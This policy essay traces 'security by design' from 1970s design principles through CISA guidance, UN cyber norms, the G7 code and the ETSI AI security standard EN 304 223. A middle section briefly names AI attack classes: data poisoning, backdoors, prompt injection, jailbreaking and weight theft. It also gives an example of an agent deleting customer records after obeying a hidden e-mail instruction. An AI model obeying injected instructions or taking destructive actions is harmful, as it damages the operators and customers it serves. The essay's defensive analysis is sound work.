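# Security by design as a link between international AI norms and AI engineering

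## What security by design means for AI systems

Security by design means treating security as a requirement from the first design decision until a system goes out of service, instead of adding protections once the system works. Computer scientists laid its foundations in the 1970s, and cyber agencies later made it public policy. Governments now apply it to AI security, the part of cybersecurity that protects AI systems, their data and their models against attack and misuse. Officials can agree on the phrase quickly, but engineers and testers need it turned into requirements they can build to and check.

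### Norms, guidelines, standards, laws and controls

A norm is an expectation of conduct that states or organisations share, and it is usually not legally binding. The best-known examples are the United Nations' norms on how states should behave in cyberspace. A guideline is advice, typically from an expert body or an agency, on how to meet an expectation. A technical standard is a document from a recognised standards body that sets out requirements or methods for a product or process. Its numbered provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A law binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can punish a breach. A control is a single safeguard in a particular system, such as a permission, a log, or a check that runs before a file loads.

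The five differ in whom they address, how binding they are and how much detail they give, which is easiest to see by tracing one expectation through them. Claire W reports in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that participants at the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 stressed a "secure by design" approach to AI development. This is a norm, a short, non-binding statement addressed to the whole field. Later that month the NCSC and its partners issued the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development, voluntary advice to companies that provide AI systems. A draft European standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), gives more detailed cybersecurity specifications for AI systems. Companies don't have to follow a standard, but once the EU's Official Journal cites it, products that follow it are presumed to meet the law behind it. Here that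 law is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of cybersecurity but leaves most of the engineering open. The most specific of the five is a control. For example, an administrator lets only one service account read the file that holds a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone with a second account can test this in a minute by trying to open the file.

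So force and detail don't rise together. The law has the force and the standard has most of the detail, and the presumption ties them to each other. (The vocabulary doesn't help: French and German speakers call a technical standard a *norme* or a *Norm*, which is where the N in "prEN" comes from.)

### From eight design principles to three company principles

The 1975 tutorial by two computer scientists, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, is the usual starting point for the history. Its eight design principles reappear in Lostri and Sherman (2024), in *“Security by Design” in Practice*, an interview study for the legal publication Lawfare. In plain words:

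- *Economy of mechanism*: keep the design small and simple.
- *Fail-safe defaults*: refuse access unless someone has granted it.
- *Complete mediation*: check every access to every object.
- *Open design*: do not depend on keeping the design secret.
- *Separation of privilege*: where feasible, require two keys instead of one.
- *Least privilege*: give each program and each user only the access the task needs.
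- *Least common mechanism*: share as little machinery between users as possible.
- *Psychological acceptability*: make protection so easy that people apply it correctly out of habit.

Adoption of these principles has been uneven. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had not taken hold, nor had attempts to codify such principles for general use. Smith, a textbook author, surveyed his field without measuring adoption, but his assessment is a useful warning that a good list of principles may not be enough to get them into products.

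The policy version of security by design is much more recent. In April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine partner agencies, including the NCSC, published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. It defines secure-by-design products as those that manufacturers build to protect reasonably against malicious actors trying to gain access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. The agencies objected that manufacturers had been shipping flawed products and fixing them later, leaving customers to apply the patches at their own expense.

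An update followed in October, after what Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) described as a listening tour among companies, nonprofits and individuals. NCSC-NZ's *Principles and approaches for secure by design software* (2023) records that the most common request was for more detail on three core principles, and gives their final names:

- Take ownership of customer security outcomes. The manufacturer, and not only the buyer, answers for how secure the product turns out to be in use.
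- Embrace radical transparency and accountability. Manufacturers publish complete and accurate records of the flaws in their products. CISA warned against treating a high count of published flaws as a bad mark, since it can also be a sign of healthy testing.
- Lead from the top. Senior executives set priorities and budgets, so the commitment has to be theirs.

The October text also applied the principles to makers of AI software and models, as Axios noted.

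Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list describes properties of a mechanism, which a reviewer can look for in the system, while the agencies' principles describe how a company should behave. To find out whether a firm has taken ownership of its customers' outcomes, a reviewer would have to read budgets, promotion criteria and support contracts, and might still be unsure. The agencies evidently saw this gap, because the April guide adds a list of tactics, most of them linked to practices in the Secure Software Development Framework of the US standards institute NIST. The tactics include programming languages that rule out common memory errors, peer review of code, and a software bill of materials (an inventory of the components in a product). Engineers can apply these much more directly than the principles. The agencies also conceded that products that are secure by design will still have vulnerabilities.

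### Secure by default

A product is secure by default if it is safe to use as delivered, without extra configuration or payment. CISA expects the manufacturer to turn on the most important protections, include them in the base price as carmakers include seatbelts, and make customers acutely aware of the risk of departing from the safe settings.

Lostri and Sherman interviewed experts at Google, Microsoft, CISA, CrowdStrike, Schneider Electric and an unnamed open-source organisation. Interviewees outside CISA saw little difference between security by design and security by default, reasoning that choosing a safe setting is itself a design decision. Lostri and Sherman found no clear distinction in CISA's own definitions either, and suggested that agencies and companies might do best to use "security by design" alone.

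That seems right conceptually, but the distinction between secure design and secure defaults is still useful to anyone who has to check a product, because the two require different evidence. A tester can check a default using only the delivered product, for example by installing an AI assistant, leaving its settings unchanged, and seeing whether it can send e-mail without asking. To find out whether the developers wrote a threat model (an account of what they are protecting, from whom, and by which routes an attack could come) before they wrote the code, the tester needs records. Ruohonen (2025), in *“By design” principles considered harmful*, points out that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to ship products in a secure-by-default configuration. He illustrates the underlying engineering idea with a firewall that blocks every connection until someone specifically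 allows it.

### Why the phrase is vague, and what would sharpen it

In *Security by Design*, the legal scholar Bygrave (2021) examined what the principle would require as a binding rule, mainly in EU law as of the end of 2021. He considered it a valuable addition to the law but found almost every part of it hard to define.

"Security" usually stands in for another concern, such as privacy, human safety, profit or state sovereignty, and its meaning shifts with whichever of these a lawmaker has in mind. Nearly everyone agrees on three core properties: confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure), integrity (no unauthorised modification) and availability (authorised users can access the system when they need it). EU laws differ in what they add to this core. The 2016 directive on network and information security adds authenticity, whereas the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds resilience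 but not authenticity. Bygrave had trouble finding a rational basis for all of this variation.

The meaning of "design" is no more settled. In the older "waterfall" method of building software, design is the step between writing requirements and programming. Other engineers use the word for everything from first concept to later modification. Translations of the EU's Cybersecurity Act also differ, with the Danish version referring to built-in security and the French version to security from the conception stage. The difference matters for AI because, under the narrow reading, a developer could declare the design finished before anyone had collected the training data. Several of Lostri and Sherman's interviewees worried that the term draws attention to the design stage and away from deployment, maintenance and retirement.

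The Cybersecurity Act and the GDPR appear to differ on how much effort security by design requires. The Act's preamble calls for protection to the highest possible degree, while the GDPR lets organisations take cost into account. Bygrave reconciles them by reading both as requiring best reasonable effort. On that reading, a successful attack does not by itself prove a breach of duty, and a reviewer has to examine what the organisation did beforehand.

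His remedy draws on Ralph and Wand's definition from the information-systems literature, in which a design is a specification of an object that an agent produces to accomplish goals in a particular environment, from given components, under stated requirements and constraints. A phrase like "security by design" becomes usable to the extent that the surrounding text specifies these elements. For an assistant that answers customers' e-mail, the following details would be enough for a tester to start work. The object is the model together with its instructions and mail account. The agents are the developer, who creates or adapts the system, and the system operator, who deploys and maintains it. The environment is one in which any stranger can write to the assistant. A requirement might be that no incoming message can cause it to disclose another customer's data, and a constraint might be that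 it must still answer ordinary questions without a human in the loop.

Bygrave wants the law to cover both organisational and technical measures, to apply during maintenance and updates as well as initial design, and to take account of what users learn in practice. He also notes that EU data protection law puts its duties on the organisations that process data, though others often make the basic design decisions. But he does not want a statute to list precise measures, because the list would date quickly. The detail must then come largely from standards, and it is unclear whether they can provide it. Lostri and Sherman end by asking whether the principles are substantial enough to turn into standards that legislators, regulators or courts could apply.

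Ruohonen is harsher, regarding most "by design" principles as slogans that can also contradict each other. Finnish authorities, following "open by design", published geolocation data and later reconsidered because it allegedly held sensitive details about critical infrastructure. His short opinion piece gives only a few examples, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts occur. In AI, the same conflict arises when a developer publishes model weights for anyone to download. The developer has chosen openness over control of access, and calling the model secure by design doesn't settle whether that choice was right.

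### The case that AI is software

CISA deliberately plays down how much AI differs from other software. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring, the agency's AI security lead and a senior technical adviser, describe AI as software that does fancy data processing. They argue that established security practices apply because AI runs on ordinary machines and has the same kinds of libraries and bugs as other software. Programs that open model files should guard against hidden code in them. AI flaws should get identifiers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, as other flaws do, and bills of materials should list models and the data they depend on. Lai and Spring think AI engineers have already put off too much of this work.

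Their best argument is that AI-specific defences matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who wants to change a model's output could craft an input that fools the model, but he could also break into the server through a known vulnerability in an unrelated component and change the output there, which attackers already know how to do. Australia's signals agency, ASD (2025), likewise advises that the security considerations for any new software, system or dataset still apply to AI components.

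The argument is weakest for attacks that do not require access to the server. Anyone who can e-mail an AI assistant can send text to its model, however well the operator has secured the server. Lai and Spring grant that some AI-specific problems remain after the standard practices are in place. They also grant that inputs crafted to fool a model differ in practice from the input-checking problems that programmers know, even if the concepts are similar.

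### What differs in AI systems

In a conventional program, a developer writes the rules and a reviewer can read them. A trained model's behaviour comes from its training data and is spread across its weights, so a reviewer can't find a faulty rule by reading the code. Because anyone who can alter the training data can alter the model's behaviour, security duties also fall on the data custodian, the person or body that controls permissions for the data an AI system uses and is responsible for the integrity of that data.

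Language models also lack a clean separation between instructions and data. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database executed them. Parameterised queries, one of CISA's tactics, prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the input can never become a command. A language model has no equivalent. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence. Developers can mark the parts and train the model to respect the marks. This can lower the rate of successful attacks, but the separation is a learned tendency and isn't enforced as it is in a database.

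Repair is harder for the same reason. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and confirm that the fault is gone. If certain wordings make a model misbehave, its developer can retrain it or filter them out, but a paraphrase may bring the behaviour back, and retraining can disrupt other behaviour. Some flaws will therefore stay in the model, and the designer has to limit their effects through least privilege and complete mediation, enforced by conventional code around the model.

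The main classes of attack follow from these properties and from the ordinary weaknesses of software:

- In *evasion*, an attacker alters an input so that the model misreads it. Lai and Spring mention inputs that hide objects from security-camera software.
- In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants harmful examples in training data to change how the model behaves. If the change shows only when a chosen trigger appears, the result is a *backdoor*.
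- In *prompt injection*, instructions hidden in content that a model reads, such as an e-mail or a web page, make it act against its user's or operator's wishes.
- In *jailbreaking*, the user is the attacker and looks for wording that gets the model to drop its restrictions.
- In *model inversion* and *data extraction*, an attacker questions a model in order to reconstruct or recover the data behind it.
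- In *model theft*, an attacker copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers.
- In a *supply-chain attack*, the harm arrives inside a model file, dataset or library that the developer took from somebody else.

Because people can extract training data from a model, Lai and Spring reason that a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to any model as tightly as access to its training data. Few public chatbots could comply with that policy if their training data included anything confidential.

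### AI security and AI safety

AI security deals with adversaries, while AI safety deals with harm from an AI system whether or not anyone attacks it, such as a wrong diagnosis, dangerous advice or an action nobody asked for. Bygrave describes a similar, long-standing division among computer engineers, in which safety experts guard against the unintended acts of well-meaning people and security experts against the deliberate acts of hostile ones. The two terms are easy to confuse. German, Spanish, Italian and Norwegian each use a single word for both, and CISA's April guide uses "safety" to mean protection from malicious cyber activity, which most people in AI would call security.

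AI security and safety overlap when an attack disables a safety measure. A jailbreak does so directly, and a thief who has copied a model's weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything. The two fields also overlap in agents, AI systems that plan and act through tools such as e-mail, code or databases. If an agent deletes a company's customer records, it may have obeyed an instruction hidden in an e-mail or misunderstood its task. Denying the agent permission to delete records prevents the loss in either case. Without that restriction, investigators have to find out which happened, because a hidden instruction requires closing the route it came through, while a misunderstanding requires improving the model or its instructions.

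## Establishing what states have agreed

An engineer who wants to know what governments expect of a secure AI system has to piece the answer together from half a dozen documents. These include AI documents that barely cover security and general computer security documents that barely cover AI. Delegations also negotiate whether to write "should" or "could", and their choice determines how much anyone can later claim that states agreed to.

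### The two UN norms that reach products

United Nations (UN) member states have discussed the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs, which in UN usage covers nearly everything digital) since the late 1990s. In *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, Kastelic (2026) traces the talks through six groups of governmental experts and two working groups open to every member state. In 2015 the fourth expert group recommended eleven voluntary, non-binding norms, lettered (a) to (k). The General Assembly welcomed the group's report without a vote and called on states to let it guide their use of ICTs.

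Most of the eleven norms are about how states treat one another. Under norm (c), for example, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts, and under norm (k) they should not harm another country's emergency response teams. A company that builds software can do little about either, but norms (i) and (j) also concern the product itself.

Under norm (i), states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that users can trust the security of ICT products. They should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and the use of "harmful hidden functions". The classic hidden function is a secret way into a router or a phone. In an AI system, it could be a backdoor that an attacker has planted in the model. The norm's wording covers that case, though the experts of 2015 probably did not have it in mind.

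Under norm (j), states should encourage the responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and pass on what they know about remedies.

Both norms apply to governments, so a company that sells a model with a planted backdoor has not breached norm (i). Whether its government had breached the norm would depend on whether it had taken reasonable steps, and the norm does not define "reasonable".

### What the 2021 guidance adds

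In 2021, the sixth expert group supplied some of the missing detail. It wrote several paragraphs on each norm, which diplomats call an "additional layer of understanding", and the General Assembly welcomed the result by consensus. On supply chains, the group suggested national frameworks for managing risk, programmes that promote good practice among suppliers and vendors, and common rules and standards that work across borders.

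The passage closest to engineering deals with hidden functions. To prevent them, states can consider requiring vendors to build safety and security into the design and development of ICT products, and to maintain both throughout the life cycle. They may also consider setting up independent and impartial certification. The vendor requirement is in substance security by design, and it includes the maintenance and updates that Bygrave wanted the law to cover. However, the wording is only that states "can consider" requiring this, so a state that considered it and decided against it would still have followed the text.

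For norm (j), the group recommended coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which finders report a flaw privately, the supplier repairs it, and both then publish. States could consider legal protection for security researchers and penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system. They can also issue guidance, in line with international technical standards, on who does what when a report comes in. The group did not settle whether a jailbreak counts as an ICT vulnerability, which matters to anyone running a reporting channel for an AI product.

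Between 2021 and 2025, delegations proposed more concrete additions to norm (i). Kastelic lists software bills of materials (Japan and Italy), certification schemes aligned with international standards (Italy), and cybersecurity labels for connected devices (Singapore). Each would give a reviewer something to inspect, but the norms section of the working group's final report included none of them.

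### What states wrote about AI in 2025

The second working group finished on 11 July 2025, when delegations adopted the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) by consensus. Diplomats usually cite it by its document number, A/80/257. Three passages bear on the security of AI systems:

- Paragraph 26, on threats: states underscored "the need to ensure the safety and security of AI systems" and of the data that developers use to train AI models.
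- Paragraph 23, also on threats: states highlighted "the critical importance of security-by-design" over the whole life of ICT products and services, as a fundamental way to reduce the risks from product vulnerabilities, hidden functions and compromised supply chains.
- Paragraph 34(g), on norm (i): states once more emphasized security by design, which in their words "should be embedded" in the work of developing and making ICT products. They added that placing product security above speed to market "should be encouraged".

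A/80/257 mentions AI and design only in separate sentences, and its section on norms does not mention AI. The conclusion that states expect AI systems to be secure by design depends on combining paragraphs from different parts of the report and assuming that an AI system is an ICT product. That assumption is easy to defend, given CISA's case that AI is software, but the conclusion is still an inference, and it would be inaccurate to cite the report as stating it.

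Delegations used "underscored", "highlighted" and "emphasized" for points they thought important, but none of these verbs commits a state to do anything. The "should" in paragraph 34(g) is firmer, but the sentence doesn't specify who should do the embedding or the encouraging. A footnote traces the passage to the group's 2024 progress report. The numbered recommendations on threats and norms mention neither AI nor security by design, and amount to further discussion and work on an unfinished voluntary checklist of practical actions. States use stronger language only when dealing with institutions. They "agree" to the terms of a permanent successor to the working group, the Global Mechanism, and they recommend establishing an online portal to help countries build capacity.

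Even weak wording has some value, because governments that agree on little else accepted it. Several delegations recorded reservations in the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025). The United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs, objecting to references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. Cuba disputed the remark in paragraph 26 that technologies are neutral, and Russia complained about treating AI as a separate topic. But none of the 19 statements contains an objection to protecting AI systems and their training data or to making products secure by design. Niger wanted to go further and suggested pairing companies' role in securing supply chains with incentives. A government that wants to require secure design from its vendors can therefore point to a text that its rivals have also accepted.

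### Three texts about AI itself

The most useful international text for an engineer is the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process. The leaders of the G7 countries and the European Union issued it on 30 October 2023 for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The sixth of its eleven actions covers security. Under it, developers should invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders across the AI life cycle. They should keep model weights in a suitably secure environment with limited access, to reduce the risk of theft and unapproved release. They should also assess their cybersecurity risks, run a process for managing vulnerabilities, review their measures regularly, and set up a programme to detect insider threats, consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. The second action covers flaws and misuse discovered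 after release, and suggests bounties for reporting weaknesses.

The code thus names an asset, the weights, and the failures a developer should prevent. No UN text is that specific. But the code doesn't say how secure the weights should be or against whom. A locked-down server that stops a curious employee may not stop an intelligence service. The code is also voluntary, and governments may implement it in different ways. No company signed it, although companies made separate pledges at Seoul in 2024 and the OECD has since set up a framework for reporting on the code.

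Two days later, on 1 November 2023, the 28 countries and the EU attending the AI Safety Summit, among them the United States and China, issued the Bletchley Declaration. It is mostly about safety in the sense of the previous section. Governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing and evaluation. The Declaration mentions cybersecurity as a field in which such models could do harm. It does not contain the phrase "secure by design", although the NCSC reports that participants stressed that approach at the summit. The difference is small, but it matters because remarks at a meeting bind governments even less than a declaration does.

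In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions; Russia and North Korea voted against. In its central paragraph, the Assembly affirms that international law, including the UN Charter and humanitarian law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The resolution is not binding, but it reaffirms obligations that states already have, which cover the early stages of a system as well as its use in combat. It contains no engineering requirements for developers who supply armed forces.

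| Text | Addressed to | Who agreed | Legal force | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN norms (i) and (j), 2015 | States | 20 governmental experts; the General Assembly without a vote | Voluntary | Supply chain integrity and the reporting of vulnerabilities; nothing on AI |
| Expert guidance, 2021 | States, with suggestions for what they could require of vendors | 25 governmental experts; the General Assembly by consensus | Voluntary | Security in design and over the life cycle, certification, coordinated disclosure |
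| United Nations final report (A/80/257), 2025 | States | The working group, open to all UN members, by consensus | Voluntary | One sentence on AI systems and training data, two on security by design |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Organisations that develop advanced AI | G7 leaders, including the EU | Voluntary | Weights, access, insiders, vulnerability management |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Governments and frontier AI developers | 28 countries and the EU | Political declaration | Safety testing and evaluation; no security measures |
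| Resolution 79/239, 2024 | States, on military AI | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstaining | Non-binding, but recalls binding law | Law applies over the life cycle; no engineering measures |

Texts endorsed by more governments generally contain less that an engineer can use. The 2021 guidance is a partial exception. It is more detailed, and every government accepted that detail because the guidance only asks them to consider its suggestions.

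### Implement the old norms or write new ones?

Delegations spoke more than 800 times on rules and norms in the second working group. According to Kastelic, their main subject was whether to carry out the eleven norms or add to them. The chair, Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, called this choice a "binary framing".

Most of the states that spoke on the subject in 2023 preferred to implement the existing norms, which they considered sufficient. They included the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia and Switzerland, as well as the 37 states for which the EU spoke. Several of them, along with Canada, Germany and Estonia, also argued that the problem is that some states ignore the norms, which a new treaty would not fix. In its statement in the United Nations compendium, Israel also maintains that states must reach a common understanding of how existing international law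 applies to ICTs before they write anything new.

Smaller countries have a more practical reason. At the Global Mechanism's first plenary, in July 2026, Tonga spoke for fifteen members of the Pacific Islands Forum, many of which are still working out which of their infrastructure is critical and who would respond to an attack on it. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript without official status, records Tonga asking for guidance, support and exchanges between countries to help them implement existing norms. Each new norm adds work for a ministry with only a handful of specialists. Colombia similarly argued that the main challenge is effective implementation, not a lack of norms.

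On the other side, Russia, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Pakistan are among those that have called for binding rules. Their case has several parts:

- *Legitimacy.* Iran and Cuba objected that a small group of experts drafted the norms in 2015 and that most countries had no say.
- *Effect.* Voluntary norms depend on political will. In July 2026 Cuba cited the yearly rise in cyberattacks as evidence that they are not enough, and called them an intermediate step.
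- *Fairness.* Russia argued that voluntary norms favour states with more developed technology.
- *Gaps.* Technology has moved on since 2015, and Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua questioned whether the old norms can keep up. Cuba and Nicaragua also see gaps in existing law that a treaty could fill.

Russia and six co-sponsors submitted a draft concept for a UN convention on international information security. Russia also points to the UN Convention against Cybercrime as proof that existing law was insufficient.

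The legitimacy argument is much weaker than it was. The General Assembly repeatedly called on states to follow the norms, and in 2025 every delegation in the working group, including Iran's and Cuba's, joined a consensus that reaffirmed them. The argument from rising attacks is harder to settle. Attacks could be rising because the norms are too weak, or because states that accepted the norms break them and would break a treaty too. A public record of what each state has done would help distinguish between these explanations, and the voluntary checklist could have been a start. But Cuba and Iran opposed it, and Russia, Egypt and even the United States had reservations.

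Brazil, South Africa, Egypt, Singapore and China say that states can implement existing voluntary norms and develop new ones at the same time. The working group included this view in its reports from 2022 onwards, but that doesn't seem to have changed many minds. In the United Nations compendium, eleven like-minded states, including Russia, China and Iran, regretted an imbalance between the two activities, while Switzerland wanted the Mechanism to concentrate on implementation first.

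States' positions on AI do not follow this division. In 2024 South Africa proposed a norm against "AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems". Later that year Bangladesh proposed that states ensure the AI technologies in ICT systems on their territory are transparent, accountable and unbiased. States adopted neither proposal. Russia, the leading advocate of binding rules, does not want AI on the agenda as a separate topic. In its view, splitting the subject into AI, quantum computing, ransomware and so on widens the technological gap between countries. So even if the states that want new rules prevail, the result might not include rules on AI.

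Engineers may not have lost much when the AI proposals failed. South Africa's sentence combines two problems, AI as a weapon and AI as a target, and only the second is AI security. Bangladesh's concerns the quality of AI systems and has little to do with attackers. Some of the other proposals that Kastelic collected would have affected products more directly, but they did not gain consensus either. China wanted suppliers to commit to telling users promptly about serious vulnerabilities and offering remedies. Kazakhstan wanted a norm on "zero trust" (checking every access continuously instead of trusting whoever is already inside the network). El Salvador wanted better protection for people who break into systems in good faith to get flaws fixed.

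A treaty would bind states, which would still have to pass laws before anything changed for developers. The 2021 guidance already invites states to pass such laws. For product security, the dispute is therefore largely about whether governments must pass them or can choose to, and a government that wants to legislate can do so before the dispute is settled.

### The Global Mechanism and its December meetings

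The General Assembly endorsed A/80/257, and with it the Global Mechanism, in resolution 80/16. The Mechanism works in five-year cycles, according to *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, an analysis by the think tank interface from shortly before the launch. Plenary sessions and thematic groups meet in the first four years, and a review conference follows in the fifth. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) scheduled the first substantive plenary for 20–24 July 2026 and the first thematic group meetings for 7–11 December.

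The thematic groups are the new element. Plenaries give each delegation a few minutes on a broad agenda item, which leaves little room for technical detail. States disagreed for a year about what the groups should cover. Russia and others wanted one for each of the five pillars of the UN framework (threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building), while the EU wanted three on practical challenges. They settled on two groups, one on specific challenges in ICT security and one on helping countries build capacity. The two share one week a year. Before the launch, interface judged that much about how they would work was still undecided.

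Access for outside organisations is also limited. They can attend plenaries only if no state objects or if all states agree to override the objection, and their role is strictly consultative. In the thematic groups, states nominate the pool of experts who give briefings. A company or university with relevant engineering knowledge can therefore contribute only if a government nominates its experts or if no state maintains an objection to its attendance.

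In July, Italy's delegate told the plenary that his country's statement drew on contributions from four stakeholders to whom Russia had objected. Italy suggested that states exchange views on baseline security principles, secure-by-design approaches throughout the life cycle of digital industrial systems, and recognised methods for assessing how mature an organisation's security is. It also called for coordinated vulnerability disclosure and legal safeguards for good-faith researchers, which would put much of the 2021 guidance on norm (j) into practice. The EU had submitted an overview of the laws, policies and institutions with which it implements each norm. Such overviews are the closest thing the process has to evidence of implementation, though each government writes its own. The speaker after Italy (Morocco according to the speakers' list, but identified as "Bangladesh" in the United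 Nations' automated transcript) asked for the list of norms to stay open because of new technologies, including AI.

AI and product security will have to compete with other topics for time at the December meetings. South Africa proposed that the first group discuss norms (f), (g) and (h), on critical infrastructure, and Malawi also asked the groups to pay close attention to them. The African Union Commission named AI among its priorities, along with critical infrastructure and international law. interface had advised European governments to press for critical infrastructure in the first two years and mentioned supply chain security as a possible theme for the third and fourth. If states follow that plan, norm (i), on supply chain security, would get its own discussion in 2028 at the earliest. The groups can only send draft recommendations to the plenary, which meets once a year and decides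 by consensus, so the December meetings cannot lead to an agreed text before 2027.

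## Rewriting a norm as a requirement that can be checked

Engineers got a formal standard for AI security without having to wait for further agreement at the United Nations. Between November 2023 and December 2025, voluntary guidelines from national cyber agencies developed into *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) that is usually cited as EN 304 223. The intermediate versions are public, so a reader can trace how individual sentences changed from advice into requirements.

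### Who wrote, endorsed and voted on the text

The chain from norm to checkable requirement starts with the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the NCSC and CISA published in November 2023 with 21 partner agencies and ministries, from 18 countries in all. Seventeen companies, universities and research institutes contributed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. China and Russia, which joined the UN consensus, did not take part.

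The Guidelines describe a well-run company in the present tense and address it as "you": you document your models, you know where your assets are. This makes them easy to read, but it is hard for a company to fail them, because they contain no "shall" and don't always make clear who "you" is. The agencies point out that fewer and fewer systems fit the simple picture of one provider and one user, because providers build on models, data and services from other companies.

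The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took on the rewriting. In a survey it had commissioned of 350 UK businesses that used AI or were considering it, 39% said they did not expect AI companies to build in any specific security features, and another 33% were unsure. Customers like these can't put much pressure on a supplier. In May 2024, DSIT published a draft code of practice in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. Eight of its twelve principles take their titles word for word from headings in the Guidelines, but DSIT replaced "you" with developers, system operators and data controllers, and used "shall" or "should" in every provision except one.

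The department then held 12 workshops and received 123 responses, five of them from governments, according to NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question, 80% supported the plan to publish a voluntary code and take it to ETSI. In *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024), members of techUK, a trade association with more than 1,000 member companies, complained that the draft went too far for a code of practice by including requirements, but lacked the detail a standard needs. Most of the members who contributed saw no need for a new national code and wanted the government to add AI to existing security standards.

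DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) reports that 45% of respondents found the draft detailed enough and 32% did not. The response calls the 45% a majority, although it is less than half. Even among satisfied respondents, the most common comment was a request for more detail. DSIT decided not to make the provisions more prescriptive and commissioned a separate implementation guide from the IT company Kainos. It published the guide on 31 January 2025 with the final text, DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which added a thirteenth principle on the end of a system's life.

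ETSI's technical committee on securing AI then took over, and in April 2025 ETSI published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223. To become a European standard, the text also had to pass an approval procedure in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on the last day. The published standard gives the dates but not the vote tally. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish EN 304 223 as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard.

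The substance of the standard had been settled for months before the vote, and the best chance to change a requirement had been to write to a British ministry in the summer of 2024. The UK code and EN 304 223 contain the same 72 provisions, with the same "shall" or "should" in every one. ETSI's changes are mostly minor. For example, it widened the definition of a system operator to include whoever maintains a system, and added notes explaining how the roles relate to those in the EU's AI Act. In January 2026 techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported that the UK would soon update its code to match the standard, though few differences remain.

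### Phases, principles and roles

ETSI arranges the 13 principles in five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle contains between two and nine numbered provisions. A count of the provisions by verb gives the following result:

| Phase | Principle | With "shall" | With "should" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness and training | 4 | 1 |
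| Design | 2. Designing for security | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Threats and risk management | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Documentation | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Testing and evaluation | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with users | 4 | 1 |
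| Maintenance | 11. Updates | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Disposal | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **49** | **23** |

Four of the 49 provisions with "shall" also contain "should". Provision 5.1.2-7, for instance, requires a due diligence assessment of any external provider and recommends making sure the provider follows the standard.

The standard assigns duties to roles, and one organisation can hold several. A bank that adapts a model and runs it on its own servers is both developer and system operator. The standard replaced the draft's "data controllers" with "data custodians" because respondents warned that "data controller" already has a meaning in data protection law. The other roles are supposed to protect two groups, end-users and affected entities. End-users are the employees and consumers who use a system. The standard confusingly defines affected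 entities as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems; DSIT presumably meant those affected indirectly.

The draft said that end-users did not have to implement the code. That sentence is gone, and provision 5.2.1-4 now lists end-users among those who "shall protect sensitive data". It is hard to see how an assessor would test a member of the public against this. The provision makes more sense for employees, whose employers can set rules on what they paste into a chatbot.

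### Where the softer verb falls

Following the standard is voluntary, so "shall" binds only organisations that claim to follow it. They must meet every "shall" but may ignore every "should", so a claim of conformance covers only the provisions written with "shall".

By the same method of counting, provisions with "shall" rose from 43 of 73 in the May 2024 draft to 49 of 72 in the final text. Several changes were substantive. For example, operators now have to apply controls to the risks they have identified, whereas the draft only recommended that they seek to. (The government response attributes this change to provision 3.4, which is still a "should" in the published code, so it is safer to cite the code.) Other changes weakened requirements. For example, the draft required operators to be able to restore a system to a known good state after an attack, but the final text only recommends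 it.

Most of the remaining recommendations concern what happens after someone has produced a document or a log. Human responsibility, documentation, testing and monitoring account for 14 of the 23. The effect is clearest when two provisions on the same subject stand side by side:

- Operators must log system and user actions, but the standard only recommends that they analyse the logs.
- Operators must adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, but whether the plan can bring back a working system is a matter of recommendation.
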